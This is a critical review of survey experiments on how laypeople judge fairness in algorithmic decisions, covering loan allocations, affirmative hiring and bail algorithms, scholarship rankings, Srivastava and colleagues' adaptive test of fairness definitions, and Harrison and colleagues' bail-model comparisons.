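The study's ratings also can't show whether people prefer demographic parity, equalised odds or any other group definition. Participants saw only two people, with no predictions and no record of who eventually repaid, and one person per group is not enough to compare approval rates or error rates. Inferring a preference for a group definition takes many choices and a different design. The study is easy to mistake for a test of group definitions because its introduction describes the COMPAS dispute and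 cites Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility proof, although the three definitions it tests can all hold at once. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, cites the study in a discussion of formal definitions that also mentions the impossibility result. *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) lists it among studies of fairness in classification.

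### Race, gender and affirmative action

The applicants' race and gender affected the ratings, which shifted towards the split that gave more to the Black or female applicant. At 90/10 and 100/20, participants in the second and third experiments rated All A above Equal only if A was Black or a woman. At 70/40, they rated Equal above All A only if A was white or a man. Saxena and colleagues interpret all three definitions as ruling out any role for race or gender once the repayment rates are known. They read the results as support for the principle of affirmative action.

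That reading is hard to justify at 90/10 and 100/20, because the Black or female applicant had a much higher repayment rate and a lender who ignored race and gender could easily have given that person all the money. The 70/40 result is closer to affirmative action, because participants thought an equal split was fairer than giving nothing to the applicant with the lower repayment rate, who was from the disadvantaged group. Even so, they rated Ratio, which gave that applicant $18,182, above Equal, which gave $25,000. No option gave the larger share to the applicant with the lower repayment rate, so participants could not express support for such a split.

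Other explanations are possible. Some participants may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and others may have thought a Black applicant with a 90% repayment rate had overcome more to get there. Saxena and colleagues didn't ask participants for their reasons. They also describe the effect by listing which comparisons were significant for each kind of applicant. This is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the ratings themselves differed, since one comparison can just reach significance while a very similar one just misses it.

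In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked directly about group preferences. Of the US residents they recruited through Prolific, another online marketplace for research participants, 598 read about an algorithm that recommends which job applicants to interview, and another 595 read about one that recommends which defendants to release on bail. Some participants read that, among similar people, the algorithm was more likely to recommend members of groups that had historically faced discrimination. Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups, or that it treated everybody equally. A control group read nothing about how it treated different groups. The researchers call the first three algorithms affirmative, discriminatory and fair, but their descriptions didn't use the words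 "affirmative" or "discriminatory" and didn't name the groups.

In both settings, participants rated the algorithm that treated everybody equally as the fairest. For hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm below the control and above the discriminatory one. For bail, they rated it about as badly as the discriminatory one. These ratings are hard to reconcile with broad public support for affirmative action, but they don't contradict the loan results, because Saxena and colleagues' participants judged a single division of money between two people, whereas Lima and colleagues' participants judged a standing policy. Someone could be pleased that a Black applicant got the loan and still object to a rule that favours Black applicants.

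Lima and colleagues put more emphasis on disagreement between groups of participants. They write that liberals rated the affirmative hiring algorithm as positively as the fair one, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the discriminatory one. For bail, non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm as fairer than white participants did. These divisions are real but fairly small. In hiring, the type of algorithm accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings, after setting aside the other factors, while its interaction with political leaning accounted for about 2%. For bail, the type of algorithm accounted for 24% and its interaction with race for 2%. The more liberal participants were, the more they said they trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm, but their fairness ratings showed no comparable trend.

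Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. When they asked participants to name marginalised groups, liberals were more likely to mention racial minorities and several other groups. That fits their explanation, but a person's politics could also explain both whom they name and what they think of the algorithms. Some participants first read two paragraphs about historical discrimination, which had no significant effect on their ratings.

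The same researchers got a different result in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, a hiring experiment with 716 participants. Information about systemic injustice made participants from advantaged groups more negative about discriminatory algorithms and participants from disadvantaged groups more positive. Opposite shifts like these can cancel out in an average, so the information in the other study may have affected some participants even though it had no overall effect.

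### Ranking students for scholarships

Alkhathlan and colleagues also showed people finished allocations, but they tested group definitions of fairness. Their 480 participants, also from Prolific, judged how a fictional school district had ranked eight students for merit scholarships. The top student got $8,000, the next $7,000, and so on down to $1,000. Participants saw each student's grade and group, either Black and white or "purple" and "yellow", and the total each group received. They rated how fair each ranking was from 1 to 6.

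The rankings came from two metrics that adapt demographic parity to ordered lists. Both range from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair). Attribute Rank Parity (ARP) compares how often each group's student ranks higher across all pairs of students from different groups. Normalized Discounted Cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) measures how much the group proportions in the top one, top two, top three, and so on differ from those in the whole ranking, with more weight on the top places.

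Suppose four purple students all have better grades than four yellow ones. Ranking by grade gives PPPPYYYY. A purple student ranks higher in all 16 mixed pairs, so ARP is 1, and purple students get $26,000 of the $36,000. If the groups alternate, as in PYPYPYPY, the purple student ranks higher in 10 pairs and the yellow student in 6. ARP is the difference between 10/16 and 6/16, or 0.25, and purple students get $20,000 while yellow students get $16,000. The order PPYYYYPP has an ARP of 0 and gives each group $18,000, but NDKL would penalise it because purple students take the top two places.

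Participants rated rankings that followed grades highest, regardless of how the metrics scored them. With four students in each group, one of the two rankings they liked best was the one that both metrics scored as completely unfair. The same happened when two students had higher grades than the other six.

Alkhathlan and colleagues also found that people generally preferred rankings that did well on NDKL to those that did well on ARP. With equal groups, the NDKL rankings came out ahead in 59 of 64 comparisons, though many of the differences weren't statistically significant. With unequal groups, the margins were narrower, at 40 to 22 and 36 to 27.

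This probably says little about the metrics, because in this experiment a better ARP score meant overruling the grades more often, up to a point. Take the scenarios in which one group has all the higher grades, and let M be the number of mixed pairs and K the number in which the student with the lower grade ranks higher. Then

ARP = |1 − 2K/M|,

which reproduces every ARP value that Alkhathlan and colleagues list for those scenarios. A perfect score requires putting the student with the lower grade first in half of all mixed pairs. With equal groups, the two rankings designed to do well on ARP reversed 7 and 8 of the 16 pairs, compared with 3 and 6 for the two designed to do well on NDKL. Anybody who wanted to stay close to the grades would therefore have preferred the NDKL rankings without caring about NDKL. Alkhathlan and colleagues themselves give closeness to the grades as the main reason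 for the preference when the groups were unequal.

A better test of whether people care about group balance is to compare two rankings that both follow grades. In one scenario, which Alkhathlan and colleagues call "fairness for free", the two groups' grades are interleaved, so ranking by grade also scores well on both metrics. In the other, ranking by grade gives one group all the top places. Their statistical model estimated a higher rating for "fairness for free" in all four conditions with equal groups, but in only three of the eight with unequal groups. They didn't present this comparison as a test, and some of the differences are tiny. At most, the results suggest that group balance mattered a little when the groups were the same size.

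The setting may have encouraged participants to focus on grades. These were merit scholarships, so a ranking that put a lower grade first would look like a mistake to anyone who took "merit" to mean grades. The instructions said a committee had made the rankings and didn't mention an algorithm. In their comments, some participants objected that students with barely passing grades had ranked above students with grades in the 80s. Others were willing to consider family circumstances or race, but wanted to know how the committee had taken them into account. They couldn't tell, for example, whether it had adjusted for poverty.

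Race affected ratings much as it did in the loan experiments, at least when grades were spread widely. When six Black students had higher grades than two white students, 92% of participants rated the grade-order ranking positively, compared with 70% of the same participants when the races were reversed. Another ranking moved some of six lower-graded students above two higher-graded ones to satisfy ARP. Only 5% rated it positively when it moved white students above Black students, compared with 18% when it moved Black students above white students. No other scenario showed a significant difference by race. Alkhathlan and colleagues describe the ARP ranking as acceptable to participants when the students moving up were Black, but even then about four out of five rated it negatively.

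## Inferring a definition from repeated choices

A single allocation can fit several fairness definitions, but one person's judgements of 20 allocations are enough to tell some of the definitions apart. Srivastava and colleagues built their survey on this idea. Their main result was that demographic parity comes closest to most people's idea of fairness. This surprised them, because they had preregistered predictions that people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine. Later papers, including *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), cite the survey as evidence that the public prefers demographic parity.

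### Twenty questions about ten people

Each participant first read about predicting either a defendant's risk of reoffending or a patient's risk of developing skin cancer. Both descriptions explained the harm each kind of mistake could do. The participant then saw ten people's true outcomes and two algorithms' predictions for them, named the more discriminatory algorithm and gave a reason in writing. Participants did this up to 20 times, with a different pair of algorithms each time, and earned $5. The race and gender of the ten people never changed. Dasch, Rice and colleagues, in *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach to Perceptions of Fairness*, list them as three white men, two white women, two Black men and three Black women.

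The main survey had four candidate definitions:

- demographic parity
- accuracy parity
- predictive parity, in the form of equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong)
- equal false negative rates (the share of true cases missed), which is the same condition as equal opportunity

A made-up test with two groups shows how one answer can distinguish between fairness definitions. Groups A and B have five people each, and three people in A and one in B have the outcome. Algorithm 1 selects two people in each group, missing one true case in A and wrongly selecting one person in B. Algorithm 2 selects four people in A and two in B, catching every true case but wrongly selecting one person in each group. Both algorithms are 80% accurate, with two mistakes each.

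Someone who favors demographic parity would call Algorithm 2 more discriminatory because it selects 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Someone who favors equal false negative rates would call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory because it misses a third of the true cases in A and none in B.

### Measuring the inequality

Srivastava and colleagues needed to measure how badly each algorithm violates each definition. They started by calculating one rate per group, such as the share of the group that the algorithm selects. They call this rate the group's "benefit", although it can also be a harm, such as the share of predictions that are wrong. They then put the groups' rates into the generalised entropy index:

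E = 1/(2N) × Σ [(b/μ)² − 1],

where N is the number of groups, b is a group's rate, μ is the average of the groups' rates, and Σ means adding up over the groups. With two groups, this simplifies to half the square of (bA − bB)/(bA + bB). For Algorithm 2's selection rates of 80% and 40%, that is ½ × (0.4/1.2)², or about 0.06.

| Definition | Algorithm 1: A, B | Index | Algorithm 2: A, B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
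| Demographic parity: selected, out of all | 40%, 40% | 0 | 80%, 40% | 0.06 |
| Accuracy parity: wrong predictions, out of all | 20%, 20% | 0 | 20%, 20% | 0 |
| Predictive parity: wrongly selected, out of selected | 0%, 50% | 0.5 | 25%, 50% | 0.06 |
| Equal false negative rates: missed, out of true cases | 33%, 0% | 0.5 | 0%, 0% | 0 |

Both rates are zero in the bottom right corner of the table, so the formula would divide by zero. The table uses 0 there because the groups are equal.

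Economists originally used the index to measure income inequality, as *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) explains. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, applied it to algorithms because most fairness definitions can establish that two algorithms are both unfair but not which is worse. The general formula is

E = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1],

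where n is the number of people and α is a constant other than 0 or 1. Srivastava and colleagues set α to 2. The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. It falls when someone with more gives some to someone with less, as long as they don't swap places. Multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number doesn't change it, and neither does swapping who has which benefit.

The index also splits into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues prove that an algorithm designed only to reduce inequality between groups can increase inequality within them so much that the total rises. Srivastava and colleagues calculated the index from the groups' rates alone, so their version leaves out inequality within groups. It also weights every group equally, whereas Speicher and colleagues weight groups by size.

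### What one answer reveals

People don't always answer consistently, so Srivastava and colleagues assumed that a follower of a definition will probably, but not certainly, choose the algorithm that violates it more. If E1 and E2 are the index values of the two algorithms under that definition, the chance of choosing Algorithm 1 is

e^E1 / (e^E1 + e^E2).

This formula, known as softmax, gives 50% when the two index values are equal and a higher chance the further E1 exceeds E2.

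Each of the four definitions starts with a probability of 25%. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each definition's probability by the chance that someone following that definition would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If a participant names Algorithm 2 in the example, the probabilities change as follows.

| Definition | Chance that a follower names Algorithm 2 | Probability of the definition afterwards |
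|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 51% | 29% |
| Accuracy parity | 50% | 28% |
| Predictive parity | 39% | 22% |
| Equal false negative rates | 38% | 21% |

A single answer does little to change the estimate of which definition a participant follows. Under the formula as published, a follower of demographic parity would choose Algorithm 2 only 51% of the time, even though it selects people in group A at twice the rate of people in group B. With two groups, the index can't exceed 0.5, so that chance can't exceed 62% in any test. With four groups, such as the combinations of race and gender, the limits are 1.5 and 82%.

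### Choosing the next test

Srivastava and colleagues showed each participant at most 20 of 9,262 possible tests. A computer picked the first at random and the rest based on the participant's earlier answers. The method, EC², comes from Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*.

EC² starts from every possible set of answers to all 9,262 tests and assigns each set to the definition that best explains it. It then links every pair of sets assigned to different definitions. An answer to a test rules out all the sets that contain the opposite answer, which cuts their links. At each step, EC² picks the test expected to cut the most links, giving more weight to links between more probable sets. When no links are left, all the remaining sets are assigned to the same definition.

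There are 2^9262 sets of answers, far too many to list, so Srivastava and colleagues used a shortcut that Golovin and colleagues had also developed. It adds up the squares of the four definitions' probabilities. The total is 0.25 when all four are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. For each remaining test, the computer calculates the total that would follow each of the two answers, averages the two totals weighted by how likely each answer is, and picks the test with the highest average. The example would raise the total by only about 0.004, so the computer would not pick it if another test would raise the total more.

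Golovin and colleagues prove that EC² needs, on average, at most a certain multiple of the number of tests that the best possible strategy would need. That multiple grows with the number of sets of answers and exceeds 12,000 for this survey, so the guarantee is no help here. Simulations are better evidence that the method works. Srivastava and colleagues simulated followers of each of the four definitions and needed about 20 chosen tests to identify the right one with high probability, compared with at least 600 random tests. Golovin and colleagues had also used the shortcut to sort 11 volunteers among four economic theories of how people choose between gambles, asking each volunteer 30 questions.

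### The results

One hundred Mechanical Turk workers took the survey for each scenario. Srivastava and colleagues matched a participant to a definition if that definition's final probability was above 80%. In a smaller follow-up with 50 participants per scenario, they replaced demographic parity with two other definitions, equal false positive rates and equal false omission rates. Equal false omission rates means that among people with a negative prediction, the same share in each group turns out to have the outcome.

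| Matched to | Main survey, crime | Main survey, cancer | Follow-up, crime | Follow-up, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | not included | not included |
| Accuracy parity | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal false positive rates | not included | not included | 32% | 18% |
| Equal false omission rates | not included | not included | 0% | 0% |
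| None | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

The share of participants whose choices matched no definition rose sharply in the follow-up. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for their main result, since people who really think in terms of demographic parity should be hard to match once it is removed. That is reasonable, but the follow-up also had five candidates instead of four and a different way of giving reasons, and either change could have made matches rarer. Among participants who did match a definition, the answers look more like the original predictions. In the crime scenario, all the matches were to equal false positive or false negative rates, and in the cancer scenario accuracy parity was the most common match. According to the paper's captions, equal false positive rates captured the majority's choices in both scenarios, but the shares were only 32% and 18%.

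In the main survey, Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, race, politics, education or age. In the crime scenario, the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives matched demographic parity. But 74% of all participants were liberal and only 19% conservative, so the figure for conservatives comes from about 20 people. A survey this small could have missed quite large differences.

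### Which mistakes were on the list?

The main survey didn't include equal false positive rates, even though Srivastava and colleagues had named them in their prediction for the crime scenario. It did include equal false negative rates, but in this scenario false negatives are people who reoffend after the algorithm predicted they wouldn't. The survey therefore couldn't identify equal false positive rates as the preferred definition of a participant who shared ProPublica's objection to COMPAS.

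Some of those participants may have been classified as favoring demographic parity, because a false positive is also a positive prediction. Suppose groups A and B each have five people, including two who will reoffend, and two algorithms both correctly flag all four reoffenders. The first algorithm also wrongly flags two people in A, while the second wrongly flags one person in each group. The first algorithm has more unequal false positive rates (67% and 0%) and more unequal rates of positive predictions (80% and 40%). Someone who objected only to the false positives would therefore object to the same algorithm as someone who favored demographic parity.

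The two definitions don't always agree. In the earlier example, unequal false positive rates count against Algorithm 1, while demographic parity counts against Algorithm 2. But the computer chose tests to tell the four listed definitions apart, not to separate demographic parity from equal false positive rates. Srivastava and colleagues could have estimated how many people they misclassified by simulating participants who care only about false positives, but the simulations they describe cover only the four listed definitions and random answers.

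The follow-up doesn't settle this, because it dropped demographic parity when it added equal false positive rates, so no participant's answers could be compared against both. In a study of bail decisions, Harrison and colleagues found a slight preference for equalising false positive rates over equalising accuracy.

### Was demographic parity just easier to see?

A participant only has to count the positive predictions in each group to judge demographic parity. Judging false negative rates requires her to find the people in each group who truly have the outcome, count how many of them the algorithm missed, and divide that count by the number who have the outcome. A participant who got tired and ignored the true outcomes would therefore appear to support demographic parity. Dasch and colleagues cite evidence that people also find demographic parity easier to understand than equal false negative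 rates.

Participants' written reasons don't always show whether they considered the true outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues give "It expected only black females to reoffend" as a typical reason from participants whose choices matched demographic parity. The person who wrote it may have thought the true outcomes didn't matter, or may not have looked at them. Some participants did use the true outcomes. One whose choices matched accuracy parity wrote that an algorithm "made more correct decisions for white people".

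Srivastava and colleagues tested the problem more directly with another version of the survey, in which 20 participants per scenario picked a reason from menus instead of writing one. The menus showed the disparities already calculated under all four definitions. In the crime scenario, the choices of 17 of the 20 participants still matched demographic parity, so difficulty with the arithmetic probably doesn't explain the main result there.

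In the cancer scenario, only 9 of 20 participants (45%) made choices that matched demographic parity, although Srivastava and colleagues write that a majority still did and that their conclusion "remains intact". With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. Even so, the drop from 73% is larger than chance would usually produce. Participants may have thought differently about cancer screening once they could see the error rates, and a larger version of this test would have been worth running.

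The researchers also guarded against inattention by accepting only workers with a 99% approval rate, letting each worker take part once and requiring a reason for every choice. These measures make careless clicking less likely, but a conscientious participant can still answer 20 similar questions in the simplest way available.

### Does "discriminatory" favour an answer?

The wording of the question may have favoured demographic parity. In everyday speech, discrimination usually means treating people differently because of their group, and people can see that difference from the predictions alone. Asking which algorithm's mistakes were less fair would have directed attention to the true outcomes. One participant asked in the feedback, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" Under demographic parity, it can be, since even a perfect algorithm can violate that definition.

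Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the framing could have affected their results and say they tried two ways of collecting reasons. But both versions asked about discrimination, so comparing them can't show how that word affected the answers. A better check would have been to give some participants the same tests but ask which algorithm was less fair, or which they would rather see used.

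### How much depends on the response model?

Srivastava and colleagues admit that they could have made many other assumptions about how people respond. One arbitrary choice was to count mistakes instead of successes. Speicher and colleagues count successes, so in place of false negative rates they would compare the share of true cases that an algorithm catches in each group. In the first example, Algorithm 1 misses 33% of the true cases in group A and none in group B, which gives an index of 0.5. If we count the cases it catches instead, 67% and 100%, the index is 0.02. The predicted chance that a follower of equal false negative rates names Algorithm 1 then falls from 62% to barely above 50%. This change makes the participant's answer almost worthless as evidence, even though the algorithm's predictions are the same.

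Some definitions are also easier to contradict than others under the model. Naming Algorithm 2 in the example counts fairly strongly against equal false negative rates, but naming Algorithm 1 counts only weakly against demographic parity. Participants who answer inconsistently could therefore be matched to whichever definition makes the weakest predictions. Srivastava and colleagues checked for this by simulating participants who answered at random, and report that the chance of demographic parity being the best match was not high. Random answering is therefore a poor explanation for matches of 80% and 73%.

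Even a genuine match doesn't mean that a participant followed a definition faithfully. In each of 20 tests, a follower of demographic parity might give a certain answer 60% of the time, while followers of the other three definitions would give it 40% of the time. A participant who gave that answer on 14 tests and the opposite on six would then end up with a 90% probability for demographic parity. The percentage measures how well a definition explains the answers compared with the other candidates, so one definition could pass 80% even if all four describe the person's thinking poorly.

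Another limitation of the index is that it doesn't record which group is worse off. Its value is the same whether an algorithm flags 80% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants or the reverse. The loan and scholarship experiments suggest that some people see those cases differently. A participant who objected only when Black defendants fared worse would appear inconsistent, even if she applied her own rule every time.

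Srivastava and colleagues assumed that at least one definition on their list represents people's judgments well. Two of them dropped that assumption in later work. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, asked participants to compare pairs of people by their circumstances, what they deserved, and how much a decision helped or harmed them. The researchers used the answers to set the parameters of a flexible family of definitions that includes most existing ones as special cases. This method can identify a definition that nobody has named, but only if the family is broad enough to include it.

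### From a common view to the right definition

Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the setting. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) objects that this assumes people judge fairness well and agree with each other. He points to the American dispute over affirmative action as evidence against both assumptions, and suggests giving more weight to the communities a decision affects most.

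The first objection is hard to answer, because a survey can't show that a popular view is right. The second is a stronger criticism of the sample than of the method. The method matches each participant to a definition separately, so it could have found that people were evenly split. But the participants had nothing at stake, and Srivastava and colleagues say that people might answer differently if an algorithm could affect them personally.

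### Accuracy or equality

The 20 tests always compared algorithms with the same accuracy, so they couldn't show whether people would accept more mistakes in return for equality. Srivastava and colleagues examined this in a separate questionnaire that asked participants which of three algorithms was morally more desirable to use.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
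| Algorithm 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Algorithm 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Algorithm 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The questionnaire had a high-stakes and a low-stakes version for each subject. In medicine, an algorithm predicted either skin cancer, where a mistake could shorten a patient's life, or the severity of flu symptoms, where a mistake meant at most two more weeks of illness. In criminal justice, a mistake could lead either to at least a year in prison or to an unnecessary bail payment of $2,000. Srivastava and colleagues had predicted that people would care more about accuracy when the stakes were high, and they report finding this in both subjects.

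Algorithm 3 is less accurate for both women and men than Algorithms 1 and 2. Moving from Algorithm 2 to Algorithm 3 lowers accuracy by four percentage points for women and six for men, and the only benefit is that accuracy becomes equal for the two sexes. Someone could care about women getting good predictions and still reject it. Only the choice between Algorithms 1 and 2 involves a conflict between the sexes, since moving from the first to the second raises accuracy by one point for women and lowers it by seven for men. Rejecting Algorithm 3 is therefore weak evidence that someone would put accuracy ahead of equality when equality helps the worse-off group.

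The two versions also differed in more than the stakes. Hospitals would use the cancer predictions to plan treatment, whereas patients would use the flu predictions to decide whether to see a doctor. The prison algorithm predicted future crimes, while the bail algorithm predicted missed court hearings. People may want accuracy more in cancer screening because lives are at risk, or because they think doctors and patients need different things from a prediction. Changing only the harm caused by a mistake, while keeping the illness or court decision the same, would have separated these explanations.

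## Asking people to choose between two imperfect models

Harrison and colleagues asked each participant to compare two models for granting bail. One model treated white and Black defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the other model did the reverse. Srivastava and colleagues had chosen their tests to distinguish between definitions, but did not require each algorithm in a pair to be fair by one definition and unfair by another.

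### The bail experiment

The 502 participants were US workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned $2.50 for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes. They read that a city wanted a model to predict which people charged with non-violent offences would show up for trial. Anyone predicted to show up would get bail, and everyone else would stay in jail. The models differed in two of four properties.

| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
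|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% | 61% |
| Outcomes (chance of getting bail) | 65% and 41% | 53% |
| False positives (mistakenly denied bail) | 45% and 24% | 35% |
| Use of race | model uses race | model doesn't use race |

Harrison and colleagues took the equal accuracy rate of 61% and the unequal outcome and false positive rates from COMPAS data, and made up the other rates. The 61% is doubtful as a measure of accuracy because, by ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right more often than that for both races. It is closer to the share of defendants rated higher-risk who reoffended. COMPAS also predicted new crimes, while the survey's imaginary city wanted to predict missed trials.

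The four properties can be paired in six ways. For each pair, some participants saw models whose unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants and others saw models whose rates disadvantaged Black defendants, so the survey had twelve versions. In one version, the first model mistakenly denied bail to 35% of defendants of each race but was 79% accurate for white defendants and only 53% accurate for Black defendants. The second model was 61% accurate for both races but mistakenly denied bail to 45% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants.

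Participants saw these rates as bar charts. They rated each model separately, then saw the two side by side and said which they would choose, with "unsure" as the middle option.

### What participants chose

Only three of the twelve versions produced a statistically significant preference.

| Choice | Disadvantaged group | Equal false positives | The alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positives or equal accuracy | White | 53.7% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
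| Equal false positives or equal accuracy | Black | 56.8% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Equal false positives or equal outcomes | White | 47.4% | 15.8% | 36.8% |

In each of the other nine versions, at least 24.4% of participants preferred each model, and at least 8.9% "definitely" preferred each. These nine included every version in which one model used race and the other didn't.

Harrison and colleagues write that each version had roughly 20 participants. That must be a slip, because 502 people divided among twelve versions is about 42 each. The percentages in the table fit groups of 41, 44 and 38; 53.7%, for example, is 22 out of 41. The 20 may come from dividing 502 by the 24 models in the survey, but every participant rated two models.

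Groups of 42 are still small. If those 41 people were a random sample, the true share preferring equal false positives could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 68%. Across the two versions that compared false positives with accuracy, 47 of 85 people chose equal false positives (55%, with a plausible range of 45% to 65%) and 14 chose equal accuracy (16%, with a range of 10% to 26%). It's therefore fairly certain that more people preferred equal false positives than equal accuracy, but unclear whether a majority did. These ranges also apply only to random samples, and Mechanical Turk workers aren't a random sample of any population.

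The evidence for preferring equal false positives over equal outcomes is weaker. The preference was significant only when white defendants were disadvantaged, with 18 people favoring equal false positives and 6 favoring equal outcomes. As in the loan experiments, a significant result in only one version doesn't establish that race made the difference. When Harrison and colleagues compared the two versions of each pair directly, they found no significant differences for any pair.

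Some of the gaps were still large. When a model gave both races the same chance of bail but had unequal false positive rates, 68.9% of participants called it mostly or completely biased if it disadvantaged Black defendants, compared with 39.5% if it disadvantaged white defendants. With about 40 people in each group, that 29-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance if it were the only comparison. But the survey allowed many comparisons, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after correcting for them. Race may well have mattered here, as it did in the loan and scholarship experiments, and a survey with fewer versions would have had a better chance of detecting its effect.

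### Was the choice really forced?

Harrison and colleagues say a developer has to choose between equal accuracy and equal false positive rates because nobody can achieve both. The proofs they cite concern other combinations, such as predictive parity with equalised odds. Accuracy and false positive rates can both be equal even when base rates differ, as with the lender's first rule, and the same is true of any other pair from accuracy, outcomes and false positives. The survey created the conflict by describing only two models. A developer might still be unable to equalise both accuracy and false positive rates with the data available, so it's useful to know which one people would give up.

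The choice between false positives and accuracy was also lopsided. Accuracy counts both jailing people who would have shown up and releasing people who won't as mistakes. The model with equal false positive rates is wrong about 21% of one group and 47% of the other, and in both groups it jails 35% of those who would have shown up. Because a group's overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates of these two mistakes, the model must release fewer than 21% of the no-shows in the first group and more than 47% in the second. So the group with the lower accuracy, which the survey treats as disadvantaged, has the same risk of wrongful jailing as the other group, and its no-shows are released more often.

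The model with equal accuracy is wrong about 39% of each group. Among people who would have shown up, it jails 24% in one group and 45% in the other. It must therefore release more than 39% of the first group's no-shows and fewer than 39% of the second's, so it is harsher on the second group in both ways. Few participants probably worked this out. But anyone who cared mainly about how the models treat defendants had little reason to pick equal accuracy, and perhaps surprisingly, only slightly more than half chose the alternative.

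Another reason to avoid the model with equal accuracy was that it was right 61% of the time, while the model with unequal accuracy averaged 66% across the two groups. The model with unequal accuracy would be more accurate overall unless the group with 53% accuracy made up more than about 69% of defendants. But participants who compared equal accuracy with equal outcomes or with race-blindness saw the same five-point advantage and showed no significant preference, so it probably doesn't explain much.

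A more basic problem is that participants may not have understood the 35% as a false positive rate. A false positive rate is a share of the people who would have shown up, but the survey described the bars as showing "what percent of defendants are" mistakenly denied bail, which literally means a share of all defendants. The participant who called 35% a high error rate may have understood it that way. On that reading both models are impossible, since no model can wrongly deny bail to 45% of a group and be right about 61% of it. The choice would still show which gap bothered people more, but not how they would react to the true error rates.

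### Neither model

After comparing the two models, participants said whether they would prefer a human judge or their choice of the models. They significantly preferred the judge in eight of the twelve versions (58.3% to 80.5%) and did not significantly prefer a model in any version. Support for the judge was highest in the version that compared a model with equal false positives to one with equal accuracy and in which white defendants were disadvantaged.

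People didn't always want a model they thought was fair. One model, which didn't use race, gave bail to more Black than white defendants. Although 80.6% of participants called it mostly or completely fair, only 44.4% of the people who saw it preferred a model to a judge. About half of the participants who rated both of their models as unbiased still chose the judge.

About three quarters of the explanations for choosing a judge mentioned judges' ability to decide case by case. One participant wrote that a judge "would be able to take race out of the equation." The survey may have encouraged this optimism, because it displayed the models' mistakes in bar charts but gave no error rates for judges. Judges face the same conflicts between definitions as models do, and may make more mistakes. Telling participants how often judges wrongly jail people of each race would have made the comparison fairer.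 Harrison and colleagues also didn't offer the option of a judge who uses a model's advice, which is closer to how courts use COMPAS.

Harrison and colleagues contrast their result with Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward's *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2018), whose participants generally trusted algorithms but saw only overall error rates. They suggest that those participants might have been less trusting if they had seen differences between races. That seems likely, though the two studies also asked different questions.

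Participants also rated models separately for fairness and bias, using the same scale for both: "not at all", "somewhat", "mostly" or "completely". The analysis counts "somewhat fair" as leaning towards unfair and "somewhat biased" as leaning towards unbiased. Someone who found a model somewhat fair and somewhat biased, which is a consistent opinion, therefore counts as thinking it unfair but unbiased. This probably accounts for some of the 39% of participants who were counted this way for at least one model. It may also help explain why participants leaned towards "not biased" for 16 of the 24 models but towards "fair" for only one.

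### Why the result differs from demographic parity

The two studies don't contradict each other on whether people prefer demographic parity to equalized false positive rates, although Harrison and colleagues describe their finding as contrary to Srivastava and colleagues'. They say Srivastava and colleagues' participants preferred demographic parity to definitions "like equalized false positive rates", but those participants were never offered the two definitions together. Only the bail experiment compared them directly, and it found a significant preference in one of its two versions.

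The two studies found different levels of support for equal accuracy. In Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario, 80% of participants made choices that matched demographic parity, and none made choices that matched accuracy parity. When Harrison and colleagues asked people to choose between equal outcomes and equal accuracy, at least 24.4% chose each option.

The results may differ because of how the information was displayed. The bail participants saw the rates already calculated, while Harrison and colleagues suggest that Srivastava and colleagues' pictures of ten people favoured demographic parity by making it the easiest definition to judge. But demographic parity did just as well in the crime scenario when menus displayed the calculated disparities, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain much of the gap unless the pictures had already drawn people's attention to the predictions.

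The wording also differed, since Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was "more discriminatory" and the bail survey asked which model people would choose. The bail survey asked about bias too, which offers a partial check on whether words like "biased" make people think of unequal outcomes. When participants explained why a model was biased, they mentioned unequal outcomes least often, in 29.7% of responses, compared with 43.4% for unequal false positive rates, 34.7% for use of race and 33.5% for unequal accuracy. Each property appeared in half of the pairs, so the figures are roughly comparable. A question about bias therefore doesn't lead everyone to demographic parity, though "discriminatory" may suggest something different from "biased".

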